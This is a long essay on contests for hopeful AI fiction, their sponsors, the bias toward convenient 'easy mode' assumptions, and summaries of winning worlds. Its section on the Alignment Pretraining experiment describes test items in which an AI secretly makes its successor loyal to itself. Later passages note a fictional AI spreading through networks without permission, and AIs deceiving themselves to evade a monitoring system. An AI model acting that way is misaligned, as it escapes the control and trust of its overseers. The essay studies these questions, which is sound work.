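### AI companies as sponsors

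Google, which sells AI, helps to fund and produce films that portray technology hopefully. It takes part in the XPRIZE contest through 100 ZEROS, its film initiative with Range, and will supply AI tools for the winning feature. In its launch post, Google wrote of inspiring the next generation through storytelling "and AI tools like Google Flow", its own product. Salesforce, the presenting sponsor, sells AI to businesses. Both companies had an executive on the jury, and XPRIZE lists a third judge, Roddenberry, among the contest's philanthropic supporters.

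Diamandis defends the arrangement by saying that people's fear of AI is growing along with the technology, so they need a positive example of where it could lead. A practical argument for it is that few organisations will put millions of dollars into an unknown filmmaker's project. A film also doesn't become false because its sponsor likes the message. Other sponsors have preferences too. The Protopian Prize favours AI that serves the public, the 2045 contest came from an institute that worries about catastrophic risks, and Hollywood studios make money from films about killer robots.

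The objection to the sponsors is that they benefit when people fear AI less, even if AI becomes no safer. Quiroz-Gutierrez noted that the contest opened soon after the payments company Block laid off 4,000 people, with its chief executive citing the capabilities of "intelligence tools". It is reasonable to fear being laid off in the same way, and a film about a kind AI doesn't make anyone's job more secure.

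Sponsors can also affect which hopeful futures people get to see. For example, an AI company might be less keen to fund a film of Plan A, in which governments hold the companies back. Film workers also object because Hollywood is in a bitter dispute over AI, and a large prize for a film that one person made with AI advertises the tools.

None of this shows that the sponsors influenced the result, and *The Gifted* also won a separate public vote. But the organisers could have avoided much of the suspicion by keeping sponsors' employees off the jury. The funding is a bigger problem than the jury because it may have discouraged some filmmakers from proposing a future with less AI. There is no way to know how many, because any such films were never submitted.

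### Stories written for AI systems

A newer argument for hopeful stories is that they could affect how AI itself behaves. A language model learns by predicting the next piece of text in a huge collection, much of it from the internet. The collection includes novels about murderous computers and research papers about AIs that deceive their developers. When a developer then tells the model that it is an AI assistant, the model in effect predicts what an AI would do. If the AIs in its training text mostly lie and seize power, the model may be more likely to do so too.

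People who hope to use this effect often call it "hyperstition", a word for a story that helps make itself true by changing how its audience behaves. On the website *Write the Future Sentient Beings Deserve*, visitors describe a situation in which an AI protects animals, digital minds or other sentient beings. The site generates a story or essay from the description and publishes it on the open web, where AI developers may collect it as training text. According to the site's guidance, writers should use specific cases, show the moral reasoning, and avoid mentioning training data or the project in the piece.

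That last instruction may produce better stories, but someone who comes across one of them elsewhere would not know why it was written. Anyone can also use the same method to promote other values, such as obedience to a particular government.

The site credits a related project, HyperstitionAI, as its inspiration. A 2026 Hyperstition contest tested whether AI could write good fiction. In Common Reader's *The 2026 Hyperstition Unslop AI fiction writing contest*, the blogger's first impression was that the results were not slop but "not especially good" either. Gwern, one of the judges, thought the best entries could be worth rereading after careful editing. Many of the stories were allegories about AI, which none of the judges had expected. The prompts had asked for everything from urban horror to martial arts comedy. Anyone who generates training stories in bulk could also end up with far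 fewer ideas than stories.

### The alignment pretraining experiment

In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues tested whether training a language model on text about AI affects how it behaves. They trained models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, and varied only the material about AI. Each model learned first from 500 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of web text, then from another 50 billion during "midtraining", which included longer and better documents and some multiple-choice questions.

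The researchers trained four main versions of the model, one of them on ordinary text. For another, they used a list of blocked terms to remove most discussion of AI, about 9 percent of the web text. They trained the other two on ordinary text with about 1 percent synthetic documents added. These documents showed AIs behaving badly in one version's training data and well in the other's.

To test the models, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 write 4,174 questions based on texts about AI safety. Each described a situation and offered a good action and a bad one designed to be tempting. One question came from a passage in *AI 2027* in which an AI called Agent-4 plans to make its successor loyal to itself. In the question, the model being tested has to design its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or, secretly, to the model's own.

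For 2,671 of the questions, other AI models wrote thousands of documents about similar situations, such as news articles, research papers, textbook chapters and science fiction passages. The remaining 1,503 questions had no documents, so the researchers could check whether the effect spread to new questions. The table gives the share of bad choices before any further training. The last two rows are for models trained on the synthetic documents only at the very end, in an extra billion tokens, half of them synthetic.

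| Training text | Questions with matching documents | Questions without |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary, plus badly behaved AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary, plus well-behaved AIs | 9% | 6% |
| Badly behaved AIs added only at the end | 74% | 68% |
| Well-behaved AIs added only at the end | 1% | 1% |

A model that guessed would make the bad choice half the time, so the rise from 45 to 51 percent is weak evidence that bad examples do harm. The 74 percent figure is much stronger evidence. Good examples had a large effect in every version, including on questions without matching documents, so the models had not just memorised answers. But the same AI wrote both sets of questions, in the same format and about the same kinds of risk.

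Developers usually train models further to be helpful and safe before releasing them, so Tice and colleagues did this too, using about two million example conversations and 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. When they then told the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model chose badly 34 percent of the time, and the one with good examples did so 9 percent of the time.

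Oddly, the model that had seen bad examples throughout its training now chose badly less often than the ordinary one, at 21 percent of the time. The researchers suggest that a model that has learned to recognise bad behaviour may be easier to train out of it. But models that saw the bad examples late in training still chose badly more than 40 percent of the time.

The practical benefit is less certain than the fall from 34 to 9 percent suggests. OLMo-2, an open model of similar size trained without these documents, scored 8 percent on the same test. Its training also differed in other ways, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but it suggests that good further training can achieve about as much. The good examples also lowered average scores on seven tests of general ability by 2 to 4 percentage points.

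The models were far smaller than the leading ones, and the researchers could not afford to repeat the training to see how much the results vary by chance. Choosing between two written options is much easier than behaving well during a long task with real tools. The method failed on a related problem, in which a model that learns one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, starts to behave badly in general. Tice and colleagues warn against concluding that the method alone makes AI robustly safe.

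### What this means for contest entries

The experiment gives little support to the idea that hopeful fiction improves AI. Tice and colleagues tested fiction separately, and it did much worse than the targeted documents. One collection consisted of 5,219 old books and stories rewritten to include a good AI, such as a *Huckleberry Finn* in which Huck has a happy and steadfast AI companion. Another had 28,872 stories about a virtuous character whose name was a special marker. A model trained on these stories did better than the ordinary model when told it was this character. This is only slight evidence that the stories helped, because the fiction models were also trained on text with most discussion of AI removed, which improves the score by itself.

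The researchers offer several explanations. The targeted documents closely resembled the test, and they were almost entirely about how an AI should act, whereas a novel has scenery, plot and other characters. They were also much shorter, averaging about 740 tokens by the paper's totals, compared with about 169,000 for a rewritten book. A model this small may also be unable to apply the lesson of a friendly companion on a raft to a decision about its own shutdown, though larger models might be better at it.

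Quantity is also a problem. If every XPRIZE entrant had posted a 5,000-word treatment online, the total would be 12.5 million words, or roughly 17 million tokens. Training for each model in the last two rows of the table ended with 500 million tokens of synthetic text, about 30 times as much. Developers choose the data used at that point, so they could use this method far more effectively than writers who post stories and hope that someone collects them.

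The experiment also doesn't give people a reason to stop writing about AI disasters. Removing most discussion of AI reduced bad choices, but the filter removed neutral discussion along with stories about evil robots, so the result doesn't show which mattered. Adding good examples worked far better than removing text, and it worked almost as well when the warnings stayed in. Many of the good examples even described an AI that considered doing something harmful and decided against it.

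A writer who wanted to help in this way would therefore write something quite unlike most contest entries, perhaps a short, detailed account of an AI that could escape its developers' control but chooses not to. *The Gifted* might even be a bad example, because its gentle AI spreads through a town's networks, apparently without anyone's permission, and the story presents this as a happy outcome.

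## The case against writing towards a good ending

The boy in *The Gifted* gets a kind AI because the story wouldn't work without one. Some critics think most hopeful AI scenarios have the same flaw, including the long and careful ones. An author who has to reach a good ending will tend to choose assumptions that make it possible, and readers may then mistake those assumptions for facts about the real world.

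### Easy mode

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027* and Plan A, raised this objection with the organisers of the 2045 contest in a comment, posted as kokotajlod, under the Future of Life Institute's launch post. He was happy for the contest to require a good future, but worried that it would become a tool for self-deception. How well things go depends partly on background variables, such as takeoff speed, the difficulty of alignment, and whether there are "warning shots", accidents that frighten people into acting before it is too late. Entrants would choose the values that helped their ending instead of the most probable ones. People who then treated the entries as targets would fail, because they could copy the characters' decisions but couldn't count on the same favourable conditions.

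He asked readers to imagine that it was January 2020 and that someone had tried to prepare the world for Covid by commissioning optimistic stories, in which few people die and the economy barely suffers. The stories would feature a virus less infectious and less deadly than the real one, masks and vaccines that work better, and more people obeying lockdowns. A government that relied on them might order a lockdown harsh enough to do a lot of economic and psychological damage but too mild to control the virus, because a mild lockdown had worked in the stories.

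The analogy is good, but Covid vaccines fit it badly. They worked very well and arrived within a year, partly because governments had paid for doses in advance. A reader in January 2020 would probably have called a story about this unrealistic. How well a vaccine can work depends on biology, but how soon it arrives depends on money and effort, and the same may be true of alignment. So authors can't always tell which parts of a good outcome are luck and which people could bring about.

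### How a good ending changes the odds

An invented example makes the objection exact. Suppose alignment has a 30 percent chance of being easy. If it is easy, things go well 80 percent of the time, and if it is hard, they go well 20 percent of the time. Out of 100 possible futures, that gives:

| | Good outcome | Bad outcome | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment is easy | 24 | 6 | 30 |
| Alignment is hard | 14 | 56 | 70 |
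| **Total** | **38** | **62** | **100** |

Alignment is easy in only 30 of the 100 futures, but in 24 of the 38 good ones (63 percent). An author who picked a good future at random would therefore usually describe a world in which alignment was easy. The requirement of a good ending produces this result even without wishful thinking.

The distortion grows with the number of background variables. If takeoff speed and warning shots each independently affected the outcome in the same way, all three variables would be favourable in 2.7 percent of all futures (0.3³) but in about 25 percent of the good ones (0.63³).

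Suppose a government reads many such entries and notices that many of them share a plan to test AI systems lightly and release them quickly. If alignment is easy, the plan raises the chance of a good outcome from 80 to 90 percent, because the benefits arrive sooner. If alignment is hard, it lowers the chance from 20 to 10 percent. Alignment is easy in 63 percent of the entries, so judging by them, the plan appears to raise the chance of a good outcome by 2.6 percentage points (0.63 × 10 − 0.37 × 10). In the real world, where the chance that alignment is easy is 30 percent, the plan lowers it by 4 points (0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 10).

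A story about raising the 20 percent avoids this problem. Its author assumes that alignment is hard and shows what people do about it, perhaps holding back the most dangerous systems until researchers can check them. If those actions would raise the 20 percent to 35, the overall chance of a good outcome would rise by 10.5 points (0.7 × 15). kokotajlod similarly advised contestants to depict a realistic future and then a series of actions that steer it somewhere good. He didn't mind if the actions were very difficult, because people can still usefully aim for them.

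A story set in the hard world isn't always more useful. If nobody could do much to raise the 20 percent, it would make sense to concentrate on the easy world. Raising the 80 percent there to 95 adds 4.5 points overall, while raising the 20 percent to 22 adds only 1.4. But an author who chooses the easy world for this reason should do so knowingly and tell readers.

### Replies from the contest

An organiser agreed with kokotajlod that the interesting cases are those where things turn out well because of people's choices rather than luck, and said the institute would consider adjusting the rules to emphasise this. The only later change marked in the launch post is an explanation of the existing ground rules.

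Jackson Wagner returned to the discussion after becoming a finalist. In his world, better decision-making institutions put humanity in a good position to develop AI safely. He admitted that he had made the spread of prediction markets sound effortless and inevitable, although he thought it was a long shot that would need hard work from many people. He hoped the story would inspire some of that work, and felt that this "somehow mitigates the sin of unrealism".

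Wagner's confession concerns a slightly different fault. People can choose to adopt prediction markets, so under kokotajlod's rule an author may include their adoption even if it is unlikely. But if the author makes it look effortless, readers who want to help don't find out whom they would have to persuade, or what went wrong the first few times.

Wagner also thought the entries were surprisingly gloomy overall, especially about giant corporations and the climate. They were mostly not gloomy about alignment, and he suspected that many entrants didn't realise it was a hard problem. If he was right, easy mode was often due to ignorance, and the organisers could have prevented some of it by giving entrants a page of explanation.

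Another reader understood the exercise as describing a utopia, and didn't expect entrants to explain how to solve alignment. That is a fair reply if the only question is whether the world in an entry would be pleasant to live in. But the institute wants to find policy ideas, and a policy that works only if alignment is easy is a bad one for a government that doesn't know how hard alignment is.

A defender of the contest argued that someone who gives AGI a 70 percent chance of ending in disaster can still honestly write about the other 30 percent. A scenario with a 0.001 percent chance would be different, because the story might make it seem much more likely than it is. Even then, the defender thought a very specific story could be a good way to describe a goal. The defender's example was a rocket company's business plan, evidently SpaceX's, that began with a private orbital rocket and ended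 with a colony on Mars, paid for by satellite internet. But people remember that plan because the company survived, and hardly anyone remembers the equally specific plans of rocket companies that went bankrupt.

### Reasoning from fiction

Authors could get every background variable right and still mislead readers, because they are writing fiction. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and AI researcher known for warning that superintelligence could kill everyone, made this argument long before the contests began. In *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007), he complained that more than half the time, when he tried to introduce the subject of advanced AI, people first brought up fiction such as *The Terminator* or *The Matrix*.

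None of these people thought the films were true, but they talked as if the events had happened on another planet and wondered whether they would happen again on this one. Yudkowsky once caught himself doing something similar. In a discussion of whether brain implants would make people much more intelligent, somebody mentioned an unimpressive character from a Vernor Vinge novel. Yudkowsky protested that the character had lost most of his hardware, then realised that he was making excuses for a fictional character.

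Some of the distortion comes from the need for an entertaining plot. Yudkowsky quoted the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who pointed out that humanity's sudden extinction may be much more probable than a war in which heroes defeat an army of robots, but wouldn't be much fun to watch. Yudkowsky argued that correcting for this is not enough, because stories don't contain probability distributions. A novelist can't give the hero a titanium sword with 30 percent probability and a crowbar with 20 percent. She has to choose one, then make hundreds of other choices, so readers get a long list of guesses presented as a single story.

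He measured the problem in bits. One bit is the information needed to halve the number of possibilities, so it takes 100 bits to single out one future from 2¹⁰⁰ equally likely ones. Nearly all of those bits are needed just to justify considering that future. Someone who begins by asking whether AIs will put us in capsules, as in *The Matrix*, or whether 2045 will be like the winning entry of a contest, has skipped about 98 of them.

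Yudkowsky also wrote that glimpsing a single word can strongly influence people's estimates of probability, an effect called priming. Psychologists have since failed to repeat several well-known priming experiments, so that part of his case looks weaker than it did in 2007, though the point about probability distributions doesn't depend on it.

Czynski, the harshest critic of the 2045 contest, used the same argument against the institute's hope of finding projects to fund. Czynski thought taking ideas for real projects from fiction was always harmful, and worse when the rules dictated the conclusion.

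This goes too far, because a story can suggest an idea without being evidence for it. The proposal that AI assistants should have a fiduciary duty to their users came out of a worldbuilding meeting, but its supporters still had to argue for it in published papers. Readers can roughly check whether they are treating a story as evidence by leaving out the characters and seeing whether the case for the policy gets weaker.

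Yudkowsky worried most that other people's fiction stops readers from using their own imaginations. That is a reason to be careful about reading the winning entries, but hardly a reason not to enter, since entrants have to imagine their own future. The worry also applies at least as strongly to films about killer robots, which were his main examples. A viewer who knows only *The Terminator* might learn from a hopeful film that AI could turn out in more than one way. But two stories are still a tiny sample of what could happen, and neither comes with an estimate of how likely it is.

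### Would a good future look frightening?

Czynski also thought that the contest's recognisable 2045 ruled out any honest picture of a good future. This complaint draws on another of Yudkowsky's essays, *Eutopia is Scary* (2009; "eutopia" means "good place"), which imagines bringing Benjamin Franklin to the early 21st century. Franklin might well agree that life had improved, but also be amazed, disgusted and frightened. Yudkowsky argued that a truly good future would affect us the same way because it was better, not because it hid some dark secret. Writers usually try to make their utopias comforting and safe, which is why so many are dull.

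Yudkowsky tried to invent a better world in which he would feel out of place. He loved the idea of science as public knowledge, so he got rid of textbooks and made discussing science in public rude, like revealing the end of a film. He kept adding ideas that offended him but that he could defend. To his surprise, he began to find this world more attractive than any of his serious proposals, which he had designed not to alarm anybody.

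One author's experience with his own imagination is weak evidence. Yudkowsky himself thought that very few of the possible changes that would disturb us are improvements, and called "I shock you therefore I'm right" an annoying non sequitur. A commenter on *31 Laws of Fun*, his summary of a series of essays on imagining better worlds, doubted the Franklin example, suggesting that Franklin might be horrified because some things in our world are horrifying and we have stopped noticing. The transhumanist ending of *AI 2040* alarmed many readers. If Yudkowsky is right, a good future would alarm people, but so would a bad one, so the readers' reaction doesn't show which kind the ending describes.

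The contest's defender replied that an honest description of a strange but good future must be able to convey why it is good. Otherwise anyone who wanted to bring it about would have three options, all immoral: take humanity there without telling anyone, make up a pleasant lie, or describe the future so frighteningly that everybody demanded to go somewhere else. Comparing infinity to the stars in the sky explains it better than comparing it to the apples in a bucket, although both comparisons fall short. And a visitor who told America's founders only that their descendants sit in front of machines all day and eat food from factories would be telling the truth but giving them the wrong idea.

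Czynski answered that nothing guarantees that a good life for people much altered by technology will sound appealing in today's language. Czynski called saying nothing "approximately correct", except that no group alive today would endorse such a future either. This may be right about the very distant future, but it is less convincing about 2045, because most people who will live through that year are already alive and would get used to the changes gradually. The defender suggested that people with a well-aligned AGI could ask it to go slowly.

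In *31 Laws of Fun*, Yudkowsky advised authors to describe a typical day in the life of someone who has been adapting to utopia for a while, not the moment of hearing the good news. A tired peasant would be delighted to learn that he never has to work again, but might be bored two months later. The advice suits the contest format quite well, since the 2045 contest's short stories gave entrants room to show such a day.

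Another way to handle the problem is to describe several futures that differ in strangeness. *Visualizing Utopia*, a post on Holden Karnofsky's blog Cold Takes, describes a range from a conservative utopia, which is today's world with a limited set of improvements, to a radical one that doesn't try to resemble today's world. The conservative utopia is clearly better than the present but not very inspiring. The radical one sounds more perfect and also scarier. The 2045 ground rules pushed entrants towards the conservative end, so the organisers could learn little about how people would react to a radical utopia.

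The defender's one remaining worry about honesty was that the most plausible route to a good 2045 might be one the institute wouldn't want to publish, such as a small secret group controlling the first AGI. Entrants who guessed this would instead write about the US, China and the EU working together, even if they thought that was less likely to work.

### Blueprints and viatopia

Many people distrust utopias whether or not AI is involved. In *Why Describing Utopia Goes Badly* (Cold Takes), Karnofsky writes that when he tried to discuss utopia, people often used "utopian" to mean naive about how the world should be organised, and one person associated it with totalitarianism.

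The philosopher Karl Popper had given reasons for this association in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945). He criticised "utopian engineering", in which leaders settle on a blueprint of the ideal society and then rebuild everything to match it. Popper thought no rational method could settle people's disagreements about the ideal, so the leaders would be tempted to use force. Rebuilding a society takes decades and meanwhile makes many people's lives worse, so the leaders learn to ignore complaints, including those that would have revealed their mistakes. And because they change so much at once, they can't tell which change caused which result. Popper preferred "piecemeal" reforms that were small enough to undo and aimed at the worst present evils, on which people agree more easily.

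The contests produce many pictures of the future, which seems a good answer to Popper but doesn't answer the easy-mode objection. Wagner, introducing the finalists of the 2045 contest, invited people to read and criticise twenty different worlds. Nobody had the power to impose any of them, and readers who dislike a world can say so without being punished. But twenty authors who all have to reach a good ending share the same bias. In the example above, adding entries would only bring the share with easy alignment closer to 63 percent.

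Popper's alternative, piecemeal reform, also has a weakness when applied to AI. It works when people can notice a mistake and correct it. If the first badly aligned superintelligence took control for good, people couldn't try again, so they would have to get at least that step right in advance. That is a reason to plan how to avoid this one disaster, but it doesn't require a blueprint for everything afterwards.

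The philosopher William MacAskill has proposed a goal between a blueprint and no goal at all. In *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?* (2026), he observes that companies are racing to build superintelligence although almost nobody has described what should come after it. He doesn't want to fill that gap with a utopia. In the copy of the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, he argues that utopias since Plato's *Republic* have had a bad record. People in each generation were sure they knew what a perfect society looked like, and their descendants found the errors obvious. He expects our descendants would find the same kind of errors in any utopia we described.

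MacAskill's alternative is "viatopia", which he defines in the text published by Forethought as a stage at which society is well placed to reach a near-best future but hasn't settled what that future is. *Why viatopia is important*, a forum post in favour of the idea, quotes his list of its likely features: the risk of an existential catastrophe is very low, many moral views can flourish, many futures are still open, and people make major decisions thoughtfully and reflectively. One possible version is the "long reflection", which he and the philosopher Toby Ord had promoted earlier. In it, a world safe from calamity takes time to debate what a good life is before committing itself.

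One invented goal for 2045 is that everybody lives in a garden city and works ten hours a week. Another is that later generations can reverse any decision a government or company makes about settling other planets. People who would love the garden city and people who would hate it could both support the second goal, which also allows for the possibility that both groups are wrong.

Viatopia isn't neutral, however. Somebody has to decide what counts as thoughtful, and people who are certain they already know the best future will see no reason to wait. Viatopia is also harder to put in a film. More seriously, it avoids Popper's objection but not kokotajlod's. A world with superintelligence can have a very low risk of catastrophe only if somebody has made the superintelligence safe, so an author can reach viatopia on easy mode, just as they can reach a utopia.

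Charbel Raphael liked the concept but doubted that any single framework would be enough. He suggested combining viatopia, as a shared aim, with many small local experiments in living well and money set aside for solving the most urgent problems one at a time. The last two are close to what Popper wanted. Raphael thought the shared aim would be the hardest part, since shared values usually come from history rather than design, although he considered the United Nations Charter a partial exception.

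### Changing the rules

kokotajlod's own remedy was to explain the problem to contestants and announce that judges would mark entries harshly for unrealistic background variables, but not for difficult actions. He thought it mattered even more to warn the people who would later use the entries.

Judges could do this by asking each entrant to list the facts on which the ending depends, with a probability for each. If an entrant gave easy alignment 30 percent and a slow takeoff 20 percent, and the two were independent, the chance of both would be 6 percent, before counting anything people do in the scenario. Readers could then decide how much to trust the scenario's policies. The judges would still have to agree on what was realistic, and they might not be able to. *AI 2040* was itself written by people who disagreed widely about the chance of surviving a race.

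They would also have to separate background variables from actions, and which is which depends on the reader. The American president can decide whether the US proposes a treaty to China, but a voter in Nairobi has about as little influence over that as over the difficulty of alignment. A plan that relies on wise American leaders may be a fair challenge to those leaders but, for everyone else, amount to assuming favorable conditions.

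Organisers could avoid both problems by assigning the background variables to entrants by lot. With the figures above, 30 of every 100 entrants would have to write about a world with easy alignment and 70 about a world with hard alignment. Some of the 70 would probably fail to find a believable route to a good ending, and it would be useful to know how many.

A simpler remedy is to set the premise and leave the ending open. *What if the world had one GPU per person?*, a GPU World writing contest with $100,000 in prizes, does this. (A GPU is the kind of chip that runs most AI systems.) Entrants must assume that the best AI stopped improving on 1 September 2026. It gets faster and cheaper but never becomes superhuman, and by 2040 the world has the equivalent of 8 billion advanced chips, enough for everyone to use a leading model all day. The organisers ask what happens next, and mention both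 tireless AI surveillance and endlessly patient tutors as possibilities.

An author who thinks this world would be miserable can say so and still win $40,000. Entrants don't have to choose convenient assumptions to reach a good ending, and because they all start from the same premise, readers know which assumption to question. Entrants can also submit nonfiction of 1,000 to 5,000 words, which lets them write "I don't know", something Yudkowsky thought no storyteller could do.

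But the premise removes the hardest problem, aligning a superintelligence, because AI never becomes superhuman. A good outcome in GPU World is therefore weak evidence about whether people could manage a superintelligence. Entrants can also still ignore practical problems, such as the power supply. Nvidia's B300, one of the chips the organisers use as their standard, can draw about 1,400 watts. Eight billion of them running at full power would need roughly 11 terawatts, about three times the world's average electricity generation. The premise requires only equivalent performance, so better chips and software could greatly reduce the power needed, but a careful author would have to explain where it comes from.

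The contest is open until 31 October 2026, and the organisers plan to announce the winners in December. The judges are Neal Stephenson, Gwern Branwen and Matt Huang of the investment firm Paradigm, which supports the contest. They will read only the ten best entries from an earlier screening, and the organisers have promised to publish the three winners. Three pieces will be enough to show whether authors free to choose any ending can write a convincing hopeful one. The organisers would have to publish a count of the endings in all the entries to show how often authors choose a hopeful one.

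## What the entries imagine and what they leave out

Most of the early objections to the 2045 contest came from people who had read only its rules. kokotajlod expected entrants to assume convenient facts, and Czynski thought nobody should take ideas for real projects from stories written to order. The finished worlds make it possible to check these objections. If entrants learned something about good futures by writing, their worlds should contain ideas that the rules did not require and that the entrants did not already believe in.

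Some entries fail this test. David Wood, who blogs as dw2, had to explain how AGI had stayed safe in his world. In his answer, later posted in *Timeline to 2045* (dw2, 2022), he credits a global safety project built around the "Singularity Principles", a list that first appeared in his own 2021 book, *Vital Foresight*. The principles may well be good, but readers can conclude from the entry only that Wood believes in them.

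### Eight winning worlds

Wood's world was not among the eight winners. The winners differ a great deal. Wagner compared "Core Central" to a United Nations report and recommended "To Light" to readers who would prefer a future of merged minds living in structures that orbit the sun.

| World | Prize | Society in 2045 | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| To Light | First | Everyone owns an equal share of humanity's resources and can live indefinitely | One aligned system, called Peace |
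| Peace Through Prophecy | Second | Governments decide with the help of prediction markets and AI analysts | The strongest AI stays inside one international project |
| Core Central | Second | Every government relies on the same AI | One system with semi-independent branches |
| Crossing Points | Second | Designers of AI listen to marginalised people; countries fight in virtual competitions | Large, costly AGIs that people consult like oracles |
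| Digital Nations | Third | People belong to online nations without territory | Digital people, modelled on the brain and raised almost like children |
| AI for the People | Third | Citizens picked by lot govern | AI that lets people communicate with animals |
| Hall of Mirrors | Third | People live in separate media bubbles | One AGI in quarantine, narrow AI everywhere else |
| Computing Counsel | Third | Technology makes people feel more connected | Advisers that help people make decisions |

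The entries differ on whether to build one AGI or many. "Core Central" has only one, because its team feared that two AGIs with slightly different ideas about how to help humanity might fight. "Digital Nations", by a team in Nairobi, has more than a thousand. They don't run out of control because the team supposed that digital people might dislike improving themselves, or might be able to think only up to a fixed speed. This is a clear case of easy mode, because nobody knows whether an AI modelled on the brain would have either limit.

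The authors of four of the worlds explained their choices at some length:

| | To Light | Peace Through Prophecy | Core Central | Hall of Mirrors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds power | A global alliance for safe AI, then the AI called Peace | National governments, guided by markets | National governments that share one AI | In the US, a few big companies; in China, the state |
| What keeps AI safe | Tests of what an AI expects to happen after its release | One joint project and control of chips | Analysis of the AI's intentions, then constant monitoring | Strict quarantine |
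| Work and wealth | Equal shares for everyone | Nobody has to work, but construction is booming | An AI that tries to reduce inequality | Office workers keep their jobs; inequality remains |
| New institution | An alliance that every advanced AI laboratory must join | Laws that pass or fail on market forecasts | A monitoring body of people and AIs | Drug-assisted therapy for settling disputes |
| Fulfilment | Very long lives and a free choice of what to become | Ambitious projects, or hobbies that pay | Tailored education and technology that builds empathy | Families, and life inside one's bubble |

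### Better government first

Jackson Wagner, Diana Gurvich and Holly Oatley made "Peace Through Prophecy", according to the Future of Life Institute's *Imagine A World*. The response to Covid had convinced Wagner that governments coordinate too badly to handle anything as hard as AI. In *Improved Governance on the Critical Path to AI Alignment by 2045*, Wagner (2022) notes that most plans in his circle try to avoid this problem by having somebody build an aligned superintelligence first and then use it to stop everyone else from building a bad one. He wanted a second plan, in which governments learn to make better decisions in time to cooperate.

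His story starts in 2024, when China encourages local governments to automate their paperwork with AI. Most provinces make modest changes, but some let economic models set certain tax rates, or use AI and prediction markets to compare policies. Other cities and then rival countries copy the successful reforms because they want the same economic growth. Each reform also makes the next one easier. For example, a government that already trusts its prediction market may be open to a different voting system if the market favours it.

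By 2045 the US has a version of futarchy, in which elected representatives choose the goals and traders in prediction markets bet on which laws would achieve them. Congress debates an index that combines measures such as life expectancy, social trust and GDP. For example, if traders expect the index to reach 104 with a housing law and 102 without it, the law passes automatically, as long as it is easy to understand and respects people's rights.

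The index becomes worth manipulating. If it measures social trust with a survey, a law that only gets people to give rosier answers could pass as easily as one that makes them trust each other. A reader of Wagner's post also quoted Vaintrob's conclusion, from a 2021 critique, that effective altruists should not spend resources promoting futarchy.

During the 2030s governments take over most of the leading AI laboratories, while their armed forces rush to adopt AI. Few people pay enough attention to alignment. Then, in 2038, AI systems on both sides of the South China Sea respond to ambiguous manoeuvres by recommending more aggressive positions. Each side's AI classifies the other's movements as threatening, and for about a day the US and China each believe the other is invading. High-level talks end this "Flash Crash War".

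Two years later, countries sign the Delhi Accords. They merge the top laboratories into one Alignment Project, nationalise chip factories and supercomputers, ban dangerous research, and cap inequality and the pace of growth. The public can still use nearly human-level AI over the internet. A few slightly superhuman AGIs work on medicine and AI safety under strict limits.

The weakest step comes in 2038, when governments miss the threat of misaligned AI until their own machines nearly start a war. By then they have had fourteen years of steadily improving forecasting, and Wagner's main reason for the reforms is that they help governments recognise threats like this one. Wagner would presumably answer that the reforms matter afterwards, because they help governments respond to the scare with a sensible treaty rather than the confusion that followed Covid. That is a smaller claim, and it depends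 heavily on luck, since a milder incident might have changed nothing and a worse one might have killed millions of people.

The treaty also needs more explanation. Wagner says the great powers cooperate because the far future will be so strange and wonderful that it makes no sense to speak of countries winning or losing. But a country that owned half the world's advanced chips might still think in those terms.

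This world has not solved alignment by 2045 either. The Accords are provisional, and Wagner hopes that "with luck" the Alignment Project will produce a superintelligence not far above human ability that can help with the next step. The question on the contest form was how AGI had stayed safe "at least so far", so entrants could leave the hardest part of alignment for after 2045.

### One AI for every country

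Seven researchers from two Cambridge centres wrote "Core Central". CSER quotes one of them, John Burden, as saying that the AGI has a primary "Core" that oversees regional Cores and others that specialise in health care, education or research. In the Future of Life Institute's *Imagine* episode on this world, the team compared the arrangement to an octopus, whose arms contain much of its brain. Each Core needs some freedom to act alone because signals take time to cross the planet, and even a short delay would feel very long to a fast mind.

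The story begins with several scares in which AI systems get out of control. These scares push researchers to work on alignment and on ways to explain what an AI is doing. Researchers then build AGI by copying the general pattern of connections in the human brain, rather than by making chatbots bigger. This design lets them do "intent analysis", which reveals what an AI plans to do.

Burden and his colleague Henry Shevlin discussed an example from an online video in which a company tells an AI to remove unlicensed music, and the AI decides to delete the songs from people's memories as well. The goal sounded harmless, and people would have had to know the plan to see the danger, so the team wanted the analysis to reveal both the goal and the plan.

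In one entry, AGI arrives in 2040. Countries that let an AI called Core Central help with their decisions see living standards rise, and others join because they don't want to miss out. All governments use it by 2043. At the end of the timeline, countries are about to vote on whether to merge into one. A Preservation and Alignment Organization, with about 10,000 human staff and parts of the AI itself, watches for Cores that go wrong, which Core Central would probably remove.

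The whole scenario depends on intent analysis, which nobody knows how to do. The team admitted this and added that an AI might defeat the analysis by deceiving itself. The monitoring body can't make up for a failure of intent analysis because, by the team's account, it can only keep a well-aligned system aligned. If Core Central's aims were slightly wrong from the beginning, the monitors would preserve those aims, and Core Central would help them do it.

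Core Central also spreads remarkably quickly. The United Nations has 193 members, so if adoption began with AGI in 2040, more than one government a week would have to join. The team thought leaders would find it hard to refuse while their neighbours prospered. But they also expected dictators to lose power under the new system, and a dictator might rather tolerate prosperous neighbours than join them and lose his position. One of the guests said he still wasn't sure how he felt about this part of the story.

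The AI collects a lot of personal data. The team assumed that people could opt out, but also suggested that those who opted in might get more benefits, such as better health care. A sick person who needs that care would have little choice but to share their data.

Still, "Core Central" benefits from its seven authors' disagreements about what good AI would look like, many of which ended up in the story. Citizens in the story argue about whether anyone can measure fulfilment, and some campaign for weaker local AIs outside the system. A politician could use these disputes as a list of questions to settle before adopting a similar AI, even if intent analysis never works.

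### Doubts the authors published elsewhere

"Hall of Mirrors" is set in a world with one AGI, DeepMind's Siren, which is kept under such tight security that even people who hear its music receive follow-up checks. Michael Vassar, who led the team behind the entry, said in the Future of Life Institute's *Imagine* episode on this world that it was "extremely contrived" for AGI to develop even that fast and for people to handle it well enough to have more than a fraction of a percent chance of survival.

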